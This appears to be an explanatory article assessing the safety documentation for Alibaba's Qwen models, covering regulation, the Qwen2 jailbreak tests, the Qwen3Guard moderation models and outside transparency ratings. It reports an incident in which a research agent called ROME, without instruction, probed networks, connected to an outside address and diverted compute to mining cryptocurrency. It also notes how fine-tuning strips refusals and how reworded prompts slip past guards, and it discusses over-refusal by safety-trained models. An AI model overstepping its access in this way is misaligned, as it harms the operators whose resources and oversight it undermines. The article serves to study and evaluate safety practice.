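# Alibaba's Qwen models and the adequacy of their safety documentation

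## The Qwen releases and what safety documentation is for

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese company Alibaba's cloud-computing arm. Most are language models, which take in text (and, in newer versions, images and video) and write text or code. Alibaba releases many of them with open weights, so anyone can download the model's learned parameters, run them on their own hardware and change them. *Alibaba Introduces Qwen3, Setting New Benchmark in Open-Source AI with Hybrid Reasoning*, a launch note on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, reports more than 300 million downloads and more than 100,000 models that other developers had derived from Qwen. Many people therefore depend on what Alibaba learned about the models' risks before release, and on how much of it Alibaba published.

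The main releases since 2024 are:

- June and September 2024: Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Open weights, mostly under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits modification and commercial use. The largest models came under Alibaba's own licence.
- April 2025, by The Decoder's dating: Qwen3, eight models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Open weights, Apache 2.0.
- September 2025: Qwen3-Max, with over a trillion parameters, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Max* (2025) introduced. Closed.
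- August 2026: Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Open weights, the first under a custom licence and the second under Apache 2.0.
- 16 November 2026: Qwen4-Max, also with 2.4 trillion parameters. Closed.
- 4 December 2026, the date of TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026): Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model for local use with 35 billion parameters. Open weights, Apache 2.0.

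"Max" is Alibaba's label for its most capable models, which it has normally kept closed since the line began in January 2025. It did not disclose the parameter count or architecture of Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Qwen3.8-Max is a partial exception. Its downloadable version handles only text and lacks the million-token context window of the version on Alibaba's servers, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The two versions share a name, but a safety test of the hosted one may not hold for the download. The article describes conditions on attribution and revenue in the custom licence but mentions none on safety.

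### Four documents and their readers

A technical report is the developer's paper on how a model was built and how it scored. Researchers use it to check claims about architecture and training, and sometimes to repeat the work. Convention doesn't require the developer to discuss safety, so a report can explain a model's attention layers very well without mentioning misuse.

A model card is a short document describing a model's use, limits and test results. On Hugging Face, where most developers share weights, it appears on the download page, so it is the one document almost every downstream user will see. A firm building a customer-service assistant can check there whether the model's licence, languages and known weaknesses suit its purpose. However, cards can be published later than weights. In August 2026, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* listed neither a technical report nor a model card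 for that model. By mid-November a card was on Hugging Face, and a Korean developer, 박 (2026), cited it for the model's layer layout in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*.

Some developers also publish a system card at release, a longer document that reports safety tests and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, summarises several. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported trials in which nine biology and two chemistry experts probed the model for help with known weapons. Anthropic described the test conditions and concluded that the model stayed below the company's threshold for novel weapons. A regulator or an outside researcher can use the evidence in the card to challenge that conclusion.

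The safety framework differs from the other three in that it comes before any particular model. It is a policy on which risks the developer tests for and what results would delay or restrict a release, and it lets outsiders hold the developer to a rule that it wrote before it knew the scores. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a summary of one on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how it works. DeepSeek considers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each, it compares the new model with existing ones:

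- If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish the weights after ordinary evaluation.
- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but stays behind the frontier, DeepSeek must carry out a further analysis, and an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of the weights.
- If it matches or beats the frontier, DeepSeek may publish the weights only when its analysis shows, and its internal records document, a sufficient margin of safety.

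Because those records are internal, an outsider who knew the rule still couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had followed it. The policy was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day. The news site Guancha (观察者网) noted the removal in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on a copy that social media users had saved.

### Why public weights raise the stakes

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct mistakes by adding a filter, suspending an abusive customer or withdrawing the model. These measures do not affect copies of the weights that thousands of strangers have already downloaded. DeepSeek points out in its policy that the weights also do not include the filters on the developer's servers.

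Refusal training stays with the model when it is copied, because its effects are in the parameters. But anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove the refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. The released model's refusal rate is therefore useful to an honest business, but it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the model.

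Tests of a version without refusals are more informative here. Anthropic ran some of its weapons tests on such versions of Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI used a checkpoint with reduced refusals for GPT-5.5. In results that the Future of Life Institute also summarises, Meta's model Muse Spark met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats without mitigations, but Meta put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower" once they were applied. For a model with public weights, it is safer to plan around the rating without mitigations. DeepSeek's policy is a partial step because it requires tests without service-level filters, but a model tested that way may still have its refusal training.

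*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. That expense provides some protection for Qwen3.8-Max by limiting who can run it, although third-party hosting companies can rent it out. Qwen3.8-27B runs on a consumer machine, so hardware expense provides hardly any protection there.

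A better objection is that open weights make safety documents less necessary, because researchers can download the model and test it themselves. DeepSeek defends open release partly on this ground, and the argument has some merit, since outsiders can study an open Qwen model in ways that they cannot study a closed one. But they can start only after the release, when it is too late to withhold the weights if the results are bad. Testing the weights also cannot show which dangers the developer looked for or what result would have changed its decision to release, so the developer has to provide that information.

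### Five questions to put to a release

The following questions serve as yardsticks for whether the documentation of a release is adequate.

1. Which risks did the developer consider? If a document is silent on biological weapons, the tests may have gone well, or nobody may have run any.
2. What did it measure? A reader needs scores, and enough about the method to judge or repeat them.
3. Which safeguards did it add, and how much did they change the results?
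4. Who outside the company tested the model, with what access, and was it before release?
5. What result would have delayed the release or kept the weights closed?

When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said it had removed training data aimed at boosting attack skills, kept data for defensive tasks such as fixing software flaws, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). This names some risks and safeguards, but to know whether the safeguards worked, a reader would also need evidence such as scores for attack skills with and without the removed data.

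Developers should not have to answer these questions in the same depth for every model. Demanding a laboratory trial for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters would be unreasonable, and a sentence explaining why the developer thought the trial unnecessary would be enough.

### What the EU and California require

Two Western sets of rules cover many of the same topics. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary text that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Under its Measure 3.2, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, signatories carry out at least state-of-the-art model evaluations, including some open-ended testing, and aim for valid and reproducible results. They send their full reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only where assessing or reducing the risk requires one.

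California's SB 53 relies more on publication. A large developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. These requirements come close to the five questions above.

It is less clear whether any of this binds Alibaba. The Code binds only its signatories, and Alibaba was not on the list the European Commission published in August 2025. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings the heaviest duties, if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 sets a higher threshold, defining a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

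As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Tokens are the word fragments in the training text, and active parameters are those the model uses for each token. The largest open Qwen3 model has 22 billion active parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters. Alibaba has not disclosed its training data, but 36 trillion tokens would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one. Reaching the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ would have taken about 175 trillion tokens.

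So the EU's systemic-risk duties plausibly apply to the largest Qwen models, and SB 53 probably does not, unless Alibaba used far more compute in later stages of training than this estimate assumes. The smaller open models fall below both thresholds, and the AI Act exempts freely licensed open models of that size from having to draw up technical documentation.

### What China requires

Alibaba's firmest obligations are in China, where the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been binding since 2023. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Future of Life Institute notes that penalties under China's binding national rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, suspension of the service and removal from app stores. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025,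 sets out the method for the assessment. It is formally voluntary, but companies follow it in practice because regulators refer to it when they judge compliance.

The standard grew out of TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that shows what the regulator meant by safety. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. Providers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them. They must also keep a matching bank of questions that the model should answer, to catch models that refuse too much.

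These tests have numerical pass marks, which is more than many voluntary policies offer. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed filing, but not their test results. The Measures also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer in Germany who downloads Qwen weights gets no assessment to read, though the process may have shaped the model. Webster similarly observes that Chinese rules are unusually well developed for services hosted inside the country, especially on censorship and monitoring.

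There is much less regulation of catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute finds no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI or defines how to assess them. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is guidance, recommends regular testing for loss of control and draws attention to knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but requires evaluation only of help with cyberattacks. It seems fair to add, as the Institute does, that Chinese companies may make few voluntary safety commitments partly because they look to regulators for direction, and regulators have given little in this area.

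Beijing could stop open-weight releases if it wanted to, as Webster points out, but by August 2026 it had not. In October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the business outlet Caixin (财新网, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026). Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both exceed that size, but the draft would change little for either. Qwen3.8-Max is exempt because it is already open source, and the controls don't cover access to Qwen4-Max through an API (a connection to a model on the company's own servers). A future open release would get an automatic licence, the commerce ministry's spokesperson told 谢 and 黄 (*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). Until the final rules take effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register and give mainly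 commercial details: the parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price.

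## What Alibaba's own documents say about safety

Alibaba's technical reports for Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 deal mostly with architecture, training data and benchmark scores. Only the Qwen2 report gives safety results for a chat model, a version trained to answer users. The most informative safety figures for Qwen3 come from a later paper about Qwen3Guard, a separate set of moderation models.

### Qwen2: one table of harmful answers

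In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how often Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the largest chat model in the series, gave harmful answers. They collected prompts that were likely to work as jailbreaks, covering four topics and several languages. They compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

| Harmful answers (%) | Qwen2-72B | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
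|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

Alibaba does not say how many prompts it used, which languages they were in, or who judged the answers. The number of prompts matters a lot when differences are this small. If there were 300 prompts on fraud, the gap between Qwen2 and GPT-4 would be three answers, which could easily be chance. With 300 prompts on illegal behaviour, a score of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent. The gap to Mixtral on privacy is more than 12 points, which would be hard to put down to chance even with 100 prompts. So the table is decent evidence that Qwen2 resisted these prompts better than Mixtral, but weak evidence that it did better than GPT-4.

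As described, the test also contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect zero in all four rows.

Yang and colleagues also mention red teaming (people deliberately trying to provoke harmful output) but give no results. They tested none of the four smaller chat models for safety. They acknowledge that the 72B model has room to improve, especially on pornography, which they consider hard even for humans to classify.

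### Qwen2.5 and Qwen3: safety in the training, not in the results

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) covers safety mainly as part of the training method. Alibaba finished the chat models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. To train the reward model, people and automated systems compared answers on six criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and debiasing. A harmless answer avoids content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour.

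These criteria can conflict. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be true, relevant and helpful but also harmful, and Alibaba's researchers do not explain how much weight they give harmlessness against the other criteria.

The only safety scores in the report are for the reward model. It picked the better answer in 92.7 percent of safety comparisons in one benchmark, Reward Bench, but in only 73.9 percent of harmlessness pairs in another, RMB. The researchers also found that a higher score on such benchmarks does not necessarily produce a better chat model. By their own account, these scores cannot replace a safety test of the models that people download, and the report contains no such test.

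*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "alignment" for five benchmarks of instruction following, human preference and writing. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and Arena-Hard estimates whether people would prefer its answers. The flagship model scored 95.6 on Arena-Hard in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro's 96.4. A reader interested in safety could easily misunderstand these results, because alignment in AI safety usually means that a model behaves as its developers or users intend, including by avoiding harm. None of the five benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email.

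The body of the report mentions safety only as a label on training data. Alibaba annotated more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, field, domain and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. The researchers do not explain how they defined unsafe data or how much of it they removed. They describe using reinforcement learning on more than 20 tasks to improve abilities such as following formats, using tools and writing in an engaging style. They do not list harmlessness among these abilities, although a reward model trained on human preferences may still have discouraged some harmful answers.

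The closest thing to a safety result is an in-house test of whether the model notices false premises in questions instead of inventing answers. Qwen3-32B's score in thinking mode rose from 50.4 to 68.1 over the last two stages of training. This result is useful for judging reliability but has little to do with misuse.

Alibaba trained six of the eight Qwen3 models by having them imitate larger ones, which took about a tenth of the computing time of the full procedure. The report contains no test of whether the smaller models also learned the larger ones' refusals. These smaller models are the easiest to run at home.

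### Rules for users

Alibaba's *Model Governance* page covers use of the models. It bans using Qwen products and services for:

- sexual exploitation of minors and other harm to them
- privacy violations, including facial recognition without consent
- promotion of violence, terrorism, hate or self-harm
- fraud and disinformation
- human trafficking and labour exploitation
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, unless the law allows it

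The page also tells users to have a qualified professional review medical, legal and financial output. It names a "Safety Evaluation Phase" in Alibaba's development process but gives no test results. The list of banned uses does not mention chemical or biological weapons.

Alibaba enforces the rules with automated checks, human review and reports from users. It can issue warnings, remove content, limit or suspend accounts, and take legal action. Most of these measures require the user to have an account, so they do not apply to people who run downloaded weights. The Apache 2.0 licence also contains no list of banned uses.

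### Qwen3Guard's three labels

The page also mentions moderation systems that block unsafe prompts and outputs. Alibaba has published moderation models of this kind, called Qwen3Guard. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes them in far more detail than any of the main reports describes safety. The models come in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, cover 119 languages and dialects, and have an Apache 2.0 licence.

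It gives each prompt or answer one of three labels. "Unsafe" means harmful in most situations and "safe" means harmless in most situations. "Controversial" is for text whose harmfulness depends on the context, or on which people could reasonably disagree. Unsafe and controversial texts also get a category:

- violence, including how to make or obtain weapons
- non-violent crime, such as hacking or drug production
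- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts, such as discrimination or harassment
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation
- jailbreaks (for prompts only)

Chemical and biological weapons have no category of their own.

The researchers had too few examples of controversial text, so they used disagreement between models to create the label. They began with 1.19 million prompts and answers, many of which Qwen models had already labelled safe or unsafe by vote, and split them in half. They trained a strict model and a loose one on the first half by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the second half, and the researchers labelled text "controversial" where the two disagreed. They repeated this with the halves swapped, then used Qwen3-32B to help correct labelling errors.

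This is a clever way to get many labels with little effort. But it applies the label "controversial" to texts near a classifier's dividing line, which may not be the texts people would argue about. The description also contradicts itself, which would make the work harder to repeat. The researchers first report that adding safe examples makes a model more permissive, then assign the mix with extra safe examples to the strict model.

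Operators of Qwen3Guard choose how to treat its middle label, "controversial". The strict setting treats controversial text as unsafe, and the loose setting treats it as safe. Suppose a user writes, "My father has dementia. How can I track his phone without him noticing?" and the guard labels the prompt controversial, under personal information. The user may be a worried daughter, but a stalker could send the same words. A dating app on the strict setting would block the prompt. An advice service for carers might use the loose setting, so the prompt would reach the main model, and the guard would then judge the answer. An answer explaining how to agree on location sharing with the family and the doctor would probably pass, but the guard might well label instructions for installing hidden spyware unsafe, in which case both settings would block them.

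### Whole texts and single tokens

Qwen3Guard has two versions. The generative version checks a complete prompt or answer and generates its verdict as text. Because chatbots display their answers as they generate them, a user may read harmful text before this version can check the full answer.

The stream version judges every token as the main model produces it. It raises an alarm only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which reduces false alarms. To train it, the researchers had to find where each harmful answer turned harmful. They cut the answer off after each token, had several models continue it, and used the generative guard to judge the continuations. If at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and another Qwen model classified the text so far as unsafe, they marked that token as the turning point.

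The stream version's accuracy is about two points lower on average. In 813 answers where human annotators had marked the first harmful sentence, it raised its first alarm in that sentence about 86 percent of the time. Reasoning text is harder for the guard, which detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67 percent of 569 samples that included the model's reasoning.

### How good the filter is

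Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags). A perfect score is 100. On seven English prompt benchmarks, the largest generative guard averages 90.0, against 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

That comparison favours Qwen3Guard, because its average uses whichever setting did better on each benchmark. On ToxicChat the guard scores 68.9 when strict and 82.8 when loose, while on Aegis it scores 91.4 when strict and 76.0 when loose. With one setting throughout, its average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard. The researchers can reasonably argue that the benchmarks apply different standards of harm and that an operator can choose the setting that fits. But an operator has to choose before seeing the correct labels, and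 the rival models got only one score each. On English answers, Qwen3Guard still leads with the strict setting alone, averaging 83.6 against 79.9 for the best rival, WildGuard-7B.

The loose setting is also much riskier in some languages than in others. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, switching from strict to loose lowers the largest guard's score from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, but from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. A company that tested the loose setting in English could end up with a very weak filter for its Arabic-speaking users.

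The Chinese results depend heavily on a test of politically sensitive content. Alibaba defines such content as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or cause social harm. It tested for this content with an in-house set of 1,412 prompts and 4,038 answers. The largest guard model scored 88.6 on the prompts in the strict setting, and no rival scored above 48.3. Without this set, its lead over PolyGuard on Chinese prompts shrinks from about 17 points to 5.

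A gap that wide suggests that the rivals follow a different policy on political speech and aren't simply worse at recognising lies. The report includes none of the political test items, so a reader can't check whether the items are all demonstrable falsehoods or include criticism that Chinese regulators dislike. A foreign company that installed the guard to stop harmful content might also block some political discussion.

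The researchers acknowledge that rephrased or disguised prompts may get past the guard, that it may flag some cultural or language groups too often, and that it does not adapt to local law. All the scores above come from Alibaba's own tests. The company has published the reasoning-text benchmark and the data on the timing of alarms, so outsiders can at least repeat those tests.

### Training a Qwen3 model with the guard

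In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the guard to further train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight chat model, on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes many disguised requests. They tried two ways of rewarding the chat model.

The first reward gave one point if the guard judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and zero otherwise. A model can always earn that point by refusing everything. The second started from a helpfulness score given by a separate reward model, then capped it at −10 for an unsafe answer and −5 for a refusal, so a model did best by giving a safe answer that was still somewhat useful.

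The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The researchers used a large Qwen3 model and WildGuard as judges so that the guard would not evaluate a model it had helped train.

| Qwen3-4B version | Safe, Qwen3 judge (%) | Safe, WildGuard (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking: original | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Without thinking: safety reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
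| Without thinking: combined reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |
| With thinking: original | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 |
| With thinking: safety reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| With thinking: combined reward | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 |

The combined reward worked well. In one printed example, the prompt is a request for a way to make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. The original model described a rigged staircase. The retrained model gave advice on motive, suspense and consequences but left out the method.

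The share of answers still rated unsafe depended on the judge. For the combined reward without thinking, WildGuard classified 1.9 percent of answers as unsafe, while the Qwen3 judge classified 13.5 percent as unsafe. Ability also declined somewhat. In thinking mode, the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

The refusal column is harder to interpret because the researchers do not explain which prompts it covers. If it covers all 2,210, the model trained only for safety must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, which is severe over-refusal. If it covers only the harmful prompts, a 96.6 percent refusal rate may not be a fault, and the table does not measure over-refusal.

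The rows for the original model matter most to someone deciding whether to use Qwen3. Alibaba had released Qwen3-4B months earlier with no safety scores in its technical report. When its researchers tested the model on prompts chosen to be difficult, their own judge rated fewer than half of the answers safe. Qwen3-4B is one of the smaller models, and the paper has no such figures for the flagship.

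### Why a filter cannot stand in for a report on the model

Qwen3Guard's F1 scores measure how well it recognises harmful text. They do not measure how often a Qwen chat model writes such text, or whether its answers would really help someone build a weapon. A reader therefore cannot use information about the guard to tell which Qwen model is the most dangerous to release.

The guard is also a separate download, so anyone can run the chat model without it, whether to save money or to get harmful answers. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues connected the stream version to the original Qwen3-4B, so that the system backed up and tried again whenever the guard flagged a problem. With thinking mode off, this raised the share of safe answers from 47.5 to 85.7 percent, according to the Qwen3 judge, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

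## How outside raters have scored the documents

Alibaba did badly in two outside ratings that cover its safety disclosures. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether a developer has published particular facts about its main model, which for Alibaba was the open-weight Qwen3. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades the whole company, and its evidence on Alibaba's flagship comes from the closed Max models.

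### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question scored zero or one against a written criterion, with a sample answer that would earn the point. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it.

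The indicators are often easy to satisfy. One covers which risks the developer considered, and its sample answer only lists five: misinformation, harassment, cybersecurity, bioweapons design and leaks of personal information.

The *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives Alibaba 26 out of 100 points. The company earned 6 of the 34 points on inputs, 12 of the 30 on the model and 8 of the 36 on use.

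| Developer | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Average of all 13 | 41 |
| DeepSeek and Meta (average of the two) | about 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | about 17 |
| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each |

The two approximate figures follow from averages that Wan and colleagues give for groups of companies.

Alibaba may have lost some points by not submitting a report on its own practices. The researchers asked every developer for one, and those that submitted one scored considerably higher. For Alibaba and five other companies, the team had to collect the evidence itself, using AI agents to search and then checking the results by hand. But a company that publishes a lot can evidently score reasonably well without submitting a report, since Anthropic was also one of the six and still beat OpenAI, which did submit one.

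### Points for architecture, zeros for risk

Alibaba did best on engineering. It earned points for releasing the weights, publishing a configuration file detailed enough to rebuild the architecture, listing the skills it had trained the model in, and reporting many capability tests at release.

The next part of the score sheet covers risk. Qwen3 scored zero on all twelve indicators, numbers 47 to 58. The right-hand column shows whether a developer could also have earned the point by stating that it did not do what the indicator describes.

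| No. | What the developer must disclose | Point for admitting to none? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | Risks considered during development | No |
| 48 | Test results for most of those risks, published at release | No |
| 49 | Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | No |
| 50 | Outside evaluators who tested the model before release, and on what terms | Yes |
| 51 | Number and type of parties contracted to evaluate risks | Yes |
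| 52 | Safety measures added in the later stages of training | Yes |
| 53 | Which measure addresses which risk | Yes |
| 54 | Risk results before and after those measures | Yes |
| 55 | Code and prompts for repeating the tests of those measures | Yes |
| 56 | Protection of the weights against theft | Yes |
| 57 | Stages of the release | No |
| 58 | Risk levels that would block, delay or change a release | Yes |

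Alibaba could have earned eight of the twelve points, raising its score from 26 to 34, with a few sentences admitting that it had hired no outside testers, set no thresholds and so on. A zero therefore means that Alibaba disclosed nothing on that item, whether or not it ran any tests.

It would also be wrong to count these zeros as twelve separate failures. A developer that publishes no list of risks can hardly report results for most of the risks on its list, or match safety measures to them, so one omission costs several points. The indicator on theft makes little sense for Qwen3, because anyone can download the weights for free. (A sentence saying so would probably have been enough for the point.)

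Some of the points Alibaba did earn also provide little information about safety. It scored on permitted users and permitted uses partly because the Apache 2.0 licence restricts neither. The index measures openness, and a clear absence of rules is easy to understand. The index also weights every indicator equally, so Alibaba earned as much for keeping a change log as it would have for stating what test result would stop a release.

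Indicator 46, just before the risk questions, covers train-test overlap, or how many of a benchmark's questions were already in the training data. A model that has seen the questions can score well without having the skill. Stanford CRFM gave Qwen3 a zero on this indicator, and no other company in the index disclosed enough either. But CRFM noted that Alibaba had published the information for Qwen2, so the company has become less open about something it already knew how to measure.

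Qwen3Guard does not appear anywhere in the score sheet. Including it would probably have changed little:

- Alibaba had already won the point for safeguards offered to outside developers, thanks to its content-moderation service.
- Indicator 48 requires results at the time of release, and the Qwen3Guard paper came out months after Qwen3.
- The paper's before-and-after figures are for a retrained Qwen3-4B, while Stanford was scoring the flagship.

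The case for an extra point is stronger on guidance for responsible use. Stanford found no such guidance, but Alibaba's Model Governance page offers some. That page may have been published after the scoring.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute relies much more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it in sheets, one for each of 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

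Seven independent experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. Each domain score is the average of their grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where an A counts as 4.0 and a D as 1.0.

In the December 2025 edition of the index, Alibaba Cloud got a D- with a score of 0.98, the lowest of eight companies. In July 2026 it got another D-, with a lower score of 0.87, but came sixth of nine. It overtook xAI and DeepSeek because both dropped from a D to an F. Mistral, which was new to the index, came last.

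| July 2026 | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Mistral | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | F | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F | F | F | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D- | D+ | B+ |
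| Overall score | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 2.66 |

The F for risk assessment is the most important grade for readers of Alibaba's documents. The evidence sheets cover five areas of possible danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or misalignment, and manipulation. The entry for Qwen 3.5 Max is "Not Mentioned" in all five. The staff also found no public mention of outside testing before release and no public bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws.

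Other companies share some of these gaps. None of the nine reported an independent review of its own safety tests, and none ran a trial on its current flagship to measure how much the model helps people do dangerous tasks. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published results on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and xAI, which failed overall, published some results on weapons knowledge and hacking.

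Z.ai, a Chinese developer that also releases open weights, told the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The panel still gave it an F. The same admission, made publicly, would have earned a point under Stanford's rules, because Stanford rewards disclosure while the panel wants the testing done. Z.ai's answer is still better than Alibaba's silence for someone deciding whether to use a model, because they know that any testing is up to them.

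### Commitments without a framework

Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety frameworks. (The DeepSeek policy that appeared and vanished in December 2026 came after the grading.) The Future of Life Institute attributes what credit these companies got in this domain to the general safety commitments they had signed. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Alibaba and Z.ai also gained a little credit for their dedicated safety teams. At Alibaba, one team works on the Qwen models and another handles security for the wider company.

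Alibaba earned the point for disclosing promises made to government bodies because Stanford CRFM identified its participation in the China AI Safety and Security Commitments Framework. The indicator covers only whether the promise is public, not whether Alibaba has kept it.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that Alibaba publish a full framework, adopt a whistleblower policy and do more safety research instead of waiting for regulators. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, supplied the indicators and some of the evidence for this domain, but the panel did the grading. The grade would therefore be only partly independent of SaferAI's own ratings.

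### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The panel also praised Alibaba for "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", meaning openness about a model's tendency to act against its developer's wishes. This is surprising because the evidence sheet on misalignment tests is blank for Qwen 3.5 Max. The report does not explain the praise, which probably refers to an incident with a research agent called ROME.

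Alibaba was training ROME, a model with 30 billion parameters, to carry out tasks on computers. During a routine training run, the model probed internal networks, opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside address and diverted some of the computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had instructed it to do any of this. The company's firewall flagged the suspicious traffic, which repeatedly coincided with particular training episodes. Wang and colleagues described the incident in the 2025 paper that introduced Alibaba's system for training agents. The reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with the problem properly.

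Alibaba deserves credit for disclosing an embarrassing internal episode that other developers can learn from. But ROME was a research agent, and the account is in a paper about training software, where few people choosing a Qwen model would look. Someone about to give a Qwen model access to an office network would want to know whether Alibaba had tested its released models for the same behaviour. The evidence sheets contain no such test for the Max model.

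The sheet on incidents also seems to contain a mistake. According to the report, Alibaba never answered the survey, yet its entry includes survey answers about emergency drills and a tested ability to roll back a model within 12 hours. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did respond and which the report describes as having some meaningful incident-response infrastructure. If reviewers attributed them to Alibaba, its C- for current harms could be slightly too high.

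### How much weight the grades can bear

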